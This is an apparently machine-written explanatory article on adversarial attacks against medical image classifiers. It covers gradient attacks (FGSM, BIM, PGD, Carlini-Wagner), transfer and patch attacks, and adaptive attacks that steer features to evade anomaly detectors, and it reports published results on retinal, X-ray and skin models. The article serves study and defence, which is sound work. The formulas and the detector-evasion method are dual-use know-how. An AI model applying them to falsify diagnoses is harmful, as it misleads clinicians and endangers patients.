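# Adversarial attacks on medical classifiers that resemble genuine data: how they work, why anomaly detectors miss them, and how vulnerable clinical models are

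## Medical classifiers, adversarial examples and anomaly detectors

A medical classifier is a program that assigns a diagnostic label to a patient's data, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina, a heart recording or a row of laboratory results. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which apply many layers of simple arithmetic with settings learned from labelled examples. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration announced its approval of the first image-reading program that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. The same year, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built classifiers for diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma, modelled on the best published ones. Small, deliberate alterations to the images made all three give wrong answers. They noted that payment for care in the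 United States often depends on the diagnosis, which creates an obvious motive for such attacks.

Computer scientists call such an altered input an adversarial example. In response, some have built anomaly detectors, which are separate tests that flag any input unlike the classifier's training data. Ordinary adversarial examples cause highly unusual activity inside a medical classifier, and these detectors catch nearly all of them. Detection becomes harder when the attacker also tries to make the altered input resemble genuine data.

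### One chest X-ray, from pixels to probability

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, trained a classifier to distinguish chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from those with no finding. Each input image has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, giving 150,528 numbers scaled to between −1 and 1. X-rays are grey, but the network, a standard design called ResNet-50, takes three channels because it was first trained on everyday colour photographs.

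Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before into new ones. These intermediate numbers are the network's features. By the second-to-last layer of this classifier only 128 of them remain, and the final layer receives nothing else about the patient. It turns them into one raw score, or logit, for each possible diagnosis *k*:

$$l_k = \sum_{n} w_{nk}\, z_n + b_k$$

Here the *z* values are the features, and the weights *w* and the constants *b* are settings from training. A feature with a large positive weight for "pneumothorax" raises that logit whenever it grows. A second formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

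$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

In an invented example, a classifier gives a healthy patient's X-ray a logit of 3 for "no finding" and 1 for "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung). Softmax converts these to probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the program reports no finding. If something shifts the logits to 1.5 and 2.5, the probabilities become 27% and 73%, and the program reports a pneumothorax in the same healthy patient.

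During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. For the healthy patient, it is 0.13 at the first set of logits and 1.31 at the second. The training procedure computes the gradient, a list of how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each of the network's settings. It then adjusts every setting slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many images.

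The same calculation works on the image if the network's settings are frozen. It yields the gradient with respect to the input, which has 150,528 numbers, one for each input value. Each number gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Developers can use this gradient to see which parts of an X-ray matter to the prediction, and attackers can use it to find which way to change each pixel.

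### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations", which are changes that an attacker adds to a genuine input. The model's answer must become wrong while the true meaning of the input stays the same. The second condition excludes some kinds of fraud. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, point out that a forger can also paint a tumour into a scan or remove one. If a classifier changes its answer as a result, it has classified the forged image correctly.

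Researchers limit the size of the change so that the input keeps its meaning. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any single input value may differ from the original. An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so a budget of 1/255 of that range lets each pixel change by at most one grey level. A pixel at 140, for example, may become 139 or 141. One grey level is the smallest difference the file format can store, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore anything smaller. Changes near that limit can still cause misclassification because they shift many values at once, all in directions that push the classifier towards an error.

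Studies measure perturbation budgets on different scales, so comparing them requires care. Bortsova and colleagues used 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is 1% of the range, or about two and a half grey levels. The study's first authors compared altered and original images side by side and found the change almost invisible on retinal photographs and tissue slides, but faintly visible on chest X-rays. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On retinal images, FGSM perturbations of this size roughly halved the classifier's performance score, from 0.86 to 0.44. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues shuffled the same perturbation values randomly among the pixels. The score was then 0.85, so the harm came almost entirely from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size.

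Adversarial examples that imitate genuine data are a form of evasion, the term NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses for attacks that alter an input to a finished model at the time of use. NIST calls attacks at the training stage poisoning, for example slipping doctored or mislabelled scans into the training data. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) makes the same distinction in radiology. The two call for different safeguards because poisoning requires access to the training process, while evasion, as Finlayson and colleagues stress, is open to anyone who can submit data to the running program.

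### Why hospitals want anomaly detectors anyway

The softmax divides 100% among the diagnoses on its list, which has no option for images that don't show a chest. *A knee cannot have lung disease*, a 2022 study of chest X-ray classification, reports that a classifier trained and tested only on chest X-rays will wrongly assign lung disease to an X-ray of a knee. Such images do reach the software in practice, for instance when a patient has several body parts X-rayed and someone mixes up the labels.

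One remedy is to screen images before they reach the classifier. *A clinical validation of VinDr-CXR* (2021) describes a working system that does this for chest X-rays. A small network estimates the probability that the image is a standard view taken from back to front. If the probability is above 0.5, the system passes the image to the diagnostic network; otherwise it reports the image as invalid. The developers trained the screening network on 9,864 scans, including side views and other body parts that an earlier filter had missed because the labels in their image files were wrong.

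A gate like this learns only from the mistakes in its training examples. An anomaly detector instead learns what genuine data look like and measures how far a new input departs from them. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019) took the features that an emphysema classifier already computes and used them to measure each new image's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the centre of the genuine data, scaled by how much those data vary in each direction. The method needed no examples of bad images. A hospital can use the score to discard a prediction, attach a warning or send the scan to a radiologist.

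Images of the wrong body part are the easy cases for a detector. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) tested detection on brain scans with simulated head movement, ghosting, uneven brightness from the magnet, herringbone stripes and random noise. Scans from unfamiliar scanners are harder, partly because it is unclear what the detector should do with them. That study counted scans from another imaging centre as in-distribution, meaning that they are statistically similar to the training data and should pass. However, *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of classifiers that compare each new image with stored typical cases, lists a different scanner as one reason an image can resemble none of those cases. Only four of the survey's core studies explicitly detected or rejected unknown inputs. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 detection methods on tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans,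 and found that choosing a detector by its performance on everyday photographs is likely to give worse results on medical images.

The knee X-ray is an accidental anomaly. Success at catching such accidents is a good reason to install a detector, but it is weak evidence that the detector would catch an input designed to evade it.

### Measuring a detector

An anomaly detector gives each input a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose ten genuine X-rays score 11, 14, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 27, 31 and 46, and five adversarial ones score 24, 35, 40, 52 and 60.

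The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. There are 50 pairs of adversarial and genuine images here, and the adversarial image scores higher in 44 of them, so the AUC is 88%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. A figure well below 50% means the detector tends to score adversarial images as more normal than genuine ones.

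A hospital, however, has to set a threshold, and the true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector catches at that threshold. If the hospital accepts false alarms on one genuine scan in ten, it can put the threshold just above 31 and catch four of the five adversarial images, a true positive rate of 80%. If it accepts no false alarms, the threshold has to be above 46 and the rate falls to 40%. The AUC is 88% in both cases. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false. If one scan in every thousand is altered, the lower threshold would flag about a hundred genuine scans per thousand.

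Çallı and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.99 for separating 21,176 ordinary chest X-rays from 14,821 with the wrong orientation or anatomy. AUC is also used to measure how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, as in the retinal scores of 0.86 and 0.44 above. An attack that fools the classifier lowers the classifier's AUC, and if the detector's AUC is also low, the detector has missed the attack.

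Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for either. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, 90 of 100 patients are healthy and a classifier is right 85 times, yet it finds only five of the ten who are ill. Similarly, the chest X-ray classifier of Ma and colleagues was right on 94% of unaltered images, but its AUC on them was only 61%, so it ranked patients not much better than chance.

### Three senses of "looks genuine"

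The claim that an adversarial example looks genuine can mean three things. The first is that a person sees nothing odd in the image. The second is that its raw data has the same statistics as genuine data, such as how pixel values vary and how neighbouring pixels relate. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gave a formal argument that adversarial examples must differ statistically from genuine training data, even when each change is tiny. The third is that the image's features, the numbers in the model's inner layers, fall where those of genuine images fall.

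An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another, so what a study means by "undetectable" depends on which test its attack passed. Ma and colleagues altered X-rays by amounts far too small to see, yet detectors that used the 128 features still distinguished altered from genuine images with an AUC above 98%. Conversely, an attacker who makes the features resemble those of genuine images may fool a detector that uses only features, but leave a pattern in the pixels that a radiologist or a statistical test could notice. The small limit on pixel changes reduces that risk for the attacker but does not remove it.

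### What the attacker knows

Results also depend heavily on how much the attacker knows, and three cases recur. In one, the attacker knows the classifier, including its settings, and can compute its gradients, but ignores any detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) calls this a zero-knowledge adversary, where "zero" refers to knowledge of the detector. Ma and colleagues obtained their high detection rates against this kind of attacker.

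In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows about the detector and designs the attack to get past both the classifier and the detector. The attacker may know everything about the detector, including its parameters, or only its type and the features it uses. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a retinal classifier twice with the same perturbation budget of 1/256. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of 99.6% against an ordinary attack, but only 6.4% when the attack also steered the features towards those of genuine images.

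In most medical studies, "white-box" means that the attacker has the classifier's parameters. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) lists knowledge of the detector separately. NIST uses "white-box" more broadly, to include knowledge of the defences as well.

The third kind of attacker has no access to the real classifier, so they train a substitute for the same task, compute the perturbation on it and hope that it also fools the real one. Bortsova and colleagues consider this method, called a transfer attack, the most realistic threat to medical systems. They assumed that the attacker could not send test inputs to the real system and learn from its answers, as some outsiders can. Their retinal classifier, pretrained on everyday photographs, had an AUC of 0.94 on clean images. Attacks from a substitute with the same design and pretraining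 lowered the AUC to 0.00, meaning that the classifier ranked healthy eyes above diseased ones almost every time. When the substitute had a different design and no pretraining, the AUC fell to 0.86.

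## How a gradient step changes a diagnosis

FGSM turns the gradient of the loss with respect to the image into a perturbation in a single step. Its formula uses a first-order approximation, which works because a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

### The best single step

Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the slope of the loss for the *i*-th input value, and δ*<sub>i</sub>* the change the attacker makes to that value. For small changes,

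$$L(x+\delta,\,y) \approx L(x,\,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible, but may not change any value by more than ε. Each term involves only one input value, so the attacker can choose the changes one at a time. Where the slope is positive, the best change is +ε. Where it is negative, the best change is −ε. Either way the term adds ε|*g<sub>i</sub>*| to the loss. Together these choices give FGSM:

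$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\,y)\big)$$

The symbol ∇*<sub>x</sub>L* stands for the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its numbers with +1 or −1. A pixel with very little influence therefore changes as much as a pixel with a lot. The budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel by less than the limit.

This form is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the classifier away from the correct diagnosis without choosing another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets it beside the targeted form, in which the attacker picks a diagnosis *t*:

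$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\,t)\big)$$

The sign is reversed because the attacker now wants a low loss, which means a high probability for *t*. If the classifier has only two possible diagnoses, the two formulas produce the same image, since making one diagnosis less likely makes the other more likely. The formulas differ when there are more labels. For example, if the classifier grades the severity of diabetic eye disease, an untargeted attack may only move the answer to the neighbouring grade.

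### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With two diagnoses, a single score *s* is enough. It is the difference between the two logits, and softmax reduces to a simpler formula:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε wherever the weight is positive and adds ε wherever it is negative. If the image has *n* values and the weights have an average absolute value of *m*, the score falls by ε*mn*.

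Suppose an image has 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1, the average weight is 0.01 and the budget is 1/255, or one grey level. Each value can shift the score by only about 0.00004, but together they can shift it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. That would lower a score of 3 (a probability of 95%) to −2.9 (5%).

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If the sign of each change is random, most of the contributions cancel, and their total typically grows with the square root of *n* instead of *n* itself. The square root of 150,528 is 388, so for weights of similar size the score typically moves by about 0.015, and the probability stays at 95%. This is why the performance of Bortsova and colleagues' retinal classifier barely dropped when they shuffled the perturbation among the pixels.

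The attacker doesn't need to get every sign right. With equal weights and 76% of the signs correct, the wrong 24% cancel an equal number of correct ones, and the score still moves by 52% of 5.9, or about 3.1, just enough to bring a score of 3 below zero. A transfer attack can therefore work even if the substitute's gradient only partly agrees with the real classifier's.

The example assumes that the average weight stays the same as images get larger. With the same average weight, the score of a 28 × 28 grey image would move by only 0.03. But if the weights shrank in proportion to the number of inputs, a large image would be no easier to attack than a small one. The change in score depends on the sum of the slopes, and Ma and colleagues suggest two reasons why this sum may be high in medical classifiers. Some medical images have complex textures, with many regions where the slope is steep.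 Networks designed for huge collections of everyday photographs may also be too large for medical tasks, which makes the loss rise sharply around each image.

### When one step fails

Deep networks are not linear, so the slopes calculated at the original image become less reliable as the image changes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured the effect on 50,000 everyday photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 labels. With a budget of 2 grey levels, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy. Raising the budget to 32 levels made little further difference. Accuracy fell towards zero only as the budget approached 128, when even people could no longer recognise the images.

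Their remedy was to take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each one. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,\,y))\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here α is the size of each small step, and clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the original image. When ε was below about 48 grey levels, BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did, and its finer changes left the content of the image intact.

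Repeating the gradient step matters most when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared single-step and repeated-step attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They searched for the smallest limit on changes to the image at which each attack worked, and counted an attack as a failure only if itworked at none of the limits they tried.

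| Answer the attacker wants | Success with one step (FGSM) | Success with repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% |
| A wrong label picked at random | 2% | 99% |
| The least likely label | 0% | 98% |

The softmax formula accounts for part of the gap. When the classifier is nearly certain of the correct label, the gradient of the targeted loss is almost exactly the gradient of the correct label's logit minus that of the target's. The other 998 labels have little effect on it because their probabilities are close to zero, so a large step can raise one of their logits above the target's. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient after each step. Once a rival label has a noticeable probability, the next step pushes it down.

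Many medical classifiers have only a few labels, and researchers usually attack them with small changes to the input, so a single step is often enough to change the diagnosis. One FGSM step cut a breast pathology classifier's accuracy on cancer images from 98.90% to 10.99%, as Li and Liu (2023) reported in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems*.

### PGD and the choice of starting point

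Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same kind of step but starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. After each step, it projects the result back to the nearest image within the budget. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, this projection is the same as the clipping in BIM, so the random start is the main practical difference.

Random starting points let an attacker run projected gradient descent (PGD) many times and keep the best result. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this to test whether a single run could miss a much worse adversarial example. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying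 only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is empirical, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

The choice of attack affects how safe a classifier appears. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples to make it resistant, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8 grey levels, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Networks trained on FGSM examples with large budgets learned to classify those examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD. At small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD found similar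 images.

### Carlini and Wagner's margin

FGSM, BIM and PGD usually work with cross-entropy, which depends on the softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a margin between logits. Their attack also looks for the smallest change that works, instead of spending a fixed budget:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} l_i(x') - l_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

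The first term measures the size of the change, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. The function *f* is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the target *t*. It is positive while the attack is failing and falls to zero when the two scores are equal. The setting κ controls how far the attack continues beyond that point. With κ at 0, a tie is enough, while with κ at 5 and two diagnoses, *f* keeps falling until the wrong diagnosis has a probability of 99.3%.

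Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of *f* and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. Losses based on probabilities are hard to balance against the size of the change. For one of them, the slope was about a millionth near the original image but about a half near the adversarial one, so a value of *c* large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

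An attack that uses the logits can also defeat a defence that only hides the gradient. Defensive distillation, a training method that was then a leading defence, had reportedly cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it made the logits roughly a hundred times larger. The softmax then gave probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, which left the earlier attacks with no direction to follow. The margin attack succeeded on every image because it used the logits directly.

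In medical studies, "CW" can refer to a slightly different attack. Ma and colleagues kept a fixed budget per pixel and ran PGD's steps on the margin instead of the cross-entropy. All four attacks are designed only to change the prediction, and none includes a term to make the result look genuine to a detector.

### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Researchers had earlier attributed the problem to extreme non-linearity, which might leave small pockets of error scattered among the correct answers. Network designers favour simple, nearly linear components because these are easier to train. A common one, the rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Between the points where units switch on or off, a network of these units behaves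 exactly like the linear model above.

Several results support this. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten digit along the FGSM direction, the logits changed in nearly straight lines, and the model gave wrong answers over a broad range of step sizes rather than in isolated pockets. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit was mostly linear on the path from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable. FGSM raised the error rate of one that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range. FGSM is exact for this type of model, so no other perturbation within that limit does more damage.

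The linear account is incomplete, however. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed against the gradient at the original image, and perturbations matched the gradient less closely as the budget increased. The account also explains how small changes combine, but doesn't fully explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Predictive but fragile patterns

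*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that those patterns carry real information about the label. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not a person could recognise it. The paper called the invisible, easily altered patterns "non-robust features". Here a "feature" is any quantity that can be computed from an image, not only the numbers in a network's inner layers.

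For two classes, let *y* be +1 or −1 and let *f* be a pattern's strength, scaled so that its average is zero. The pattern is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A fragile pattern can predict a diagnosis accurately and still be reversed by a small change to the image. For example, X-rays might contain a faint pattern of lighter and darker points spread over all 150,528 values. The pattern has a strength of half a grey level in patients with a disease and is reversed in healthy people. Nobody could see it, because individual pixels vary by about 20 grey levels from one patient to the next. If those variations are independent, averaging the pattern's strength over the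 whole image reduces them to 20/√150,528, or about 0.05 grey levels. The average is then close to +0.5 for nearly every ill patient and −0.5 for nearly every healthy one, so a classifier that uses it will almost never be wrong. But an attacker can turn −0.5 into +0.5 by changing each pixel by one grey level.

In this invented case, the attack changes each pixel only slightly but shifts the pattern by about twenty times its normal variation. Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a simple mathematical model with two bell-shaped classes. The classifier in that model is vulnerable because ordinary distance limits the attacker, while Mahalanobis distance reflects how strongly a change affects the classifier.

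Their main experiment tested whether fragile patterns alone could teach a network to classify real images. They gave each training image a random new label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict that label. To a person, the results looked like the original photographs with meaningless labels. A new network trained on them still correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all the images in each category the same wrong label, so a network relying on visible features would answer wrongly. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%.

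This account also explains transfer attacks. Networks trained separately on similar data can pick up the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns for one network will often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Other researchers dispute what the patterns are and how much they explain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and not quirks of the data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations of images from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves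 accepted that adversarial examples may have other causes.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the share of those other causes. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbation also affected four copies trained from different random starting points. They classed an example as a "bug" of the attacked network if the copies hardly responded. On CIFAR-10, about 64% of successful attacks were bugs by their loosest threshold when the perturbation budget was 1/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. Medical studies often use budgets near the lower figure, so some of their adversarial examples may be bugs too. However, the percentages may not apply to medical images, which usually have many more pixels.

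### The test on biomedical images

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment on five data sets from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. The sets included tissue slides, chest X-rays, CT and ultrasound. For each set, they trained a classifier from scratch, because a network pretrained on other images would already have learned patterns from them. They perturbed the training images that it classified correctly, with a budget of 4/255 and a random target label, and trained a second classifier on the results. They then tested the second classifier on genuine images with the correct labels.

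It scored well above chance on all five sets. On tissue slides (PathMNIST), balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, was 59.24%, against 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it was 81.62%, against 50%. The overall pattern was the same with a larger budget of 8/255.

Mouton and colleagues also included adversarial examples in training so that classifiers would rely less on fragile patterns. They compared these "robust" classifiers with ordinary ones on clean images and on images with blurring, noise, changed contrast and other artificial faults. The table shows balanced accuracy for two of the datasets, tissue slides and retinal scans (OctMNIST).

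| Data set | Ordinary, clean images | Robust, clean images | Ordinary, degraded images | Robust, degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five sets, the robust classifiers were 2 to 12 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones on clean images, but did better on degraded images in every set except the pneumonia X-rays. Under a strong combination of attacks, they kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the ordinary classifiers fell to almost zero. The loss on clean images suggests that some of what makes the ordinary classifiers vulnerable also helps them to diagnose. If adversarial examples were only bugs, removing the weakness would not have to reduce accuracy.

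The fragile patterns could come from the disease, or from the way a laboratory stains its slides or a scanner processes its images, if that differs between diagnoses in the data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these sources, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so either kind of pattern would have raised the score. Mouton and colleagues suggest testing on independently collected data next. They used images of only 32 × 32 pixels and expect similar results at higher resolution, but have not checked.

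## How far clinical image classifiers fail under attack

Finlayson and colleagues chose diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma because classifiers for them were among the best-known successes of medical deep learning and the data were public. They built each classifier by taking a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs and retraining it on medical images. For the retinal photographs and X-rays, they put all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set, so that a classifier could not score higher by memorising patients.

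The test images were attacked in two ways. PGD made changes too small to see, while an adversarial patch covered part of the image with a conspicuous pattern optimised over the whole training set. The same patch works on any image, so the attacker doesn't need to see the image first. Each attack was run once with the classifier's own gradients and once as a transfer attack from a separately trained network of the same design. The table gives accuracy, then AUC.

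| Test images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0%, 0.910 | 94.9%, 0.937 | 87.6%, 0.858 |
| PGD, white-box | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01%, 0.002 | 15.1%, 0.014 | 37.9%, 0.071 |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 | 0%, 0.000 |
| Patch, transfer | 3.9%, 0.000 | 9.7%, 0.004 | 1.4%, 0.000 |
| Patch from a genuine image | 78.5%, 0.828 | 92.1%, 0.539 | 67.5%, 0.482 |

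The classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence. Their average confidence was 100% under white-box PGD, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images, so a warning triggered by low confidence would not have gone off.

The last row is a control in which the patch was a genuine image that the classifier had labelled with high confidence, pasted over part of another image. It did much less harm than the optimised patch, so covering part of the image explains only some of the damage. On X-rays, the control patch lowered the AUC almost to chance, but accuracy stayed at 92.1% because most of the X-rays show no finding.

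### How small the change can be

Ma and colleagues rebuilt the three tasks from the same public collections, again with ResNet-50, and looked for the smallest budget at which white-box attacks worked. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 1/255. "CW" is their fixed-budget version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Attack | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
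| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A single-step attack caused the classifiers to mislabel nearly all the retinal images and X-rays. They still classified almost a third of the skin images correctly after that attack, but the iterative attacks made them mislabel nearly all of those too. The skin test set had only 533 images, so the fractions of a percent in the skin column represent one or two images.

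The chest X-ray classifier had an AUC of only 0.61 on unaltered images, against 0.937 for Finlayson and colleagues' version, so its 94% accuracy is due in large part to the high proportion of healthy patients in the data. That imbalance doesn't explain its failure under attack, because a program that always reported "no finding" would have kept its 94% accuracy, whereas PGD made this classifier report a collapsed lung in every healthy patient. Poor training is unlikely to be the main cause either, since Finlayson and colleagues' better classifier failed just as completely.

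Ma and colleagues then reduced the budget to 0.3/255. PGD still cut the X-ray classifier's accuracy to 0.6%, and FGSM cut it to 16.3%. These changes are smaller than one grey level, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file would round most of them away. Even 1/255 is only half a grey level if it refers to the network's input scale, which runs from −1 to 1. These results apply to an attacker who can pass numbers straight to the network, or who works with a file format that stores finer gradations, as many X-ray and CT files do.

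Classifiers for other kinds of scan also fail under attack, though less completely. Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, trained separate cancer classifiers and tried three gradient attacks on each. In the worst cases, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.5% on mammograms and from 93.6% to 6.3% on MRI. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that helps to set radiation doses by rating how visible a small insert is in CT scans of a plastic test object. FGSM changed up to 75% of the ratings. Attacks on the network's estimates of the insert's position succeeded less often, about 25% of the time with small perturbations and 42% with moderate ones.

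### Are medical models easier to fool than photograph models?

Ma and colleagues concluded that medical images are much easier to attack than photographs. Their attacks on medical images generally succeeded with budgets below 1/255, while attacks on photographs often needed more than 8/255. Later papers have repeated this conclusion. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, describes medical systems as substantially less stable than models of natural images, but it supports this with accuracies for CT, mammography and MRI only, and none for natural images.

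This comparison is weak because Ma and colleagues took the figure for photographs from another paper, where the attacker had to produce one chosen label out of 1,000. Their own attacks only had to produce an error, which with two labels means the other label. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM on ImageNet with and without a chosen target and found that producing any error is much easier. A closer comparison is Kurakin and colleagues' FGSM test, in which a budget of two grey levels halved accuracy on ImageNet. The retinal and X-ray classifiers still lost more accuracy with a smaller budget, but the gap is much narrower than eightfold, and the networks had different designs.

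Attacks also reduced accuracy further when classifiers had more labels to choose from. Ma and colleagues trained X-ray classifiers with two, three and four labels and attacked them with FGSM at 0.3/255. Accuracy fell to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively. Extra labels give the attacker more possible wrong answers to aim for, but they also made the tasks harder, with accuracy on unaltered images falling from 94.0% with two labels to 84.3% with four. By this reasoning, a photograph classifier with 1,000 labels should be easier to fool than a medical one with two. A study that compared them without accounting for the number of labels could therefore underestimate how fragile medical models are.

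Input size cannot explain the gap between ImageNet and medical models, because both take images of 224 × 224 pixels. Ma and colleagues proposed two explanations, complex texture and oversized networks, but their evidence for both is limited. They found that the pixels with the steepest gradients covered larger areas in some medical images, but accepted that photographs can have complex textures too. They gave more weight to network size, because the features inside their medical classifiers looked simple and the loss rose far more sharply around medical images than around photographs. However, they showed this with plots around individual images. Training large and small networks on the same task and attacking both would provide stronger evidence.

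*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a 2026 paper on malaria microscopy, lists further reasons other researchers have suggested for why medical classifiers may be fragile: scans are highly standardised, labelled examples are scarce, and diseased areas often resemble their background. Finlayson and colleagues also mention standardisation, but as a practical advantage for attackers. Someone attacking a self-driving car must allow for changing light and angles, whereas medical images have fixed positioning and exposure. Attackers would have this advantage even if medical classifiers were no more fragile than others.

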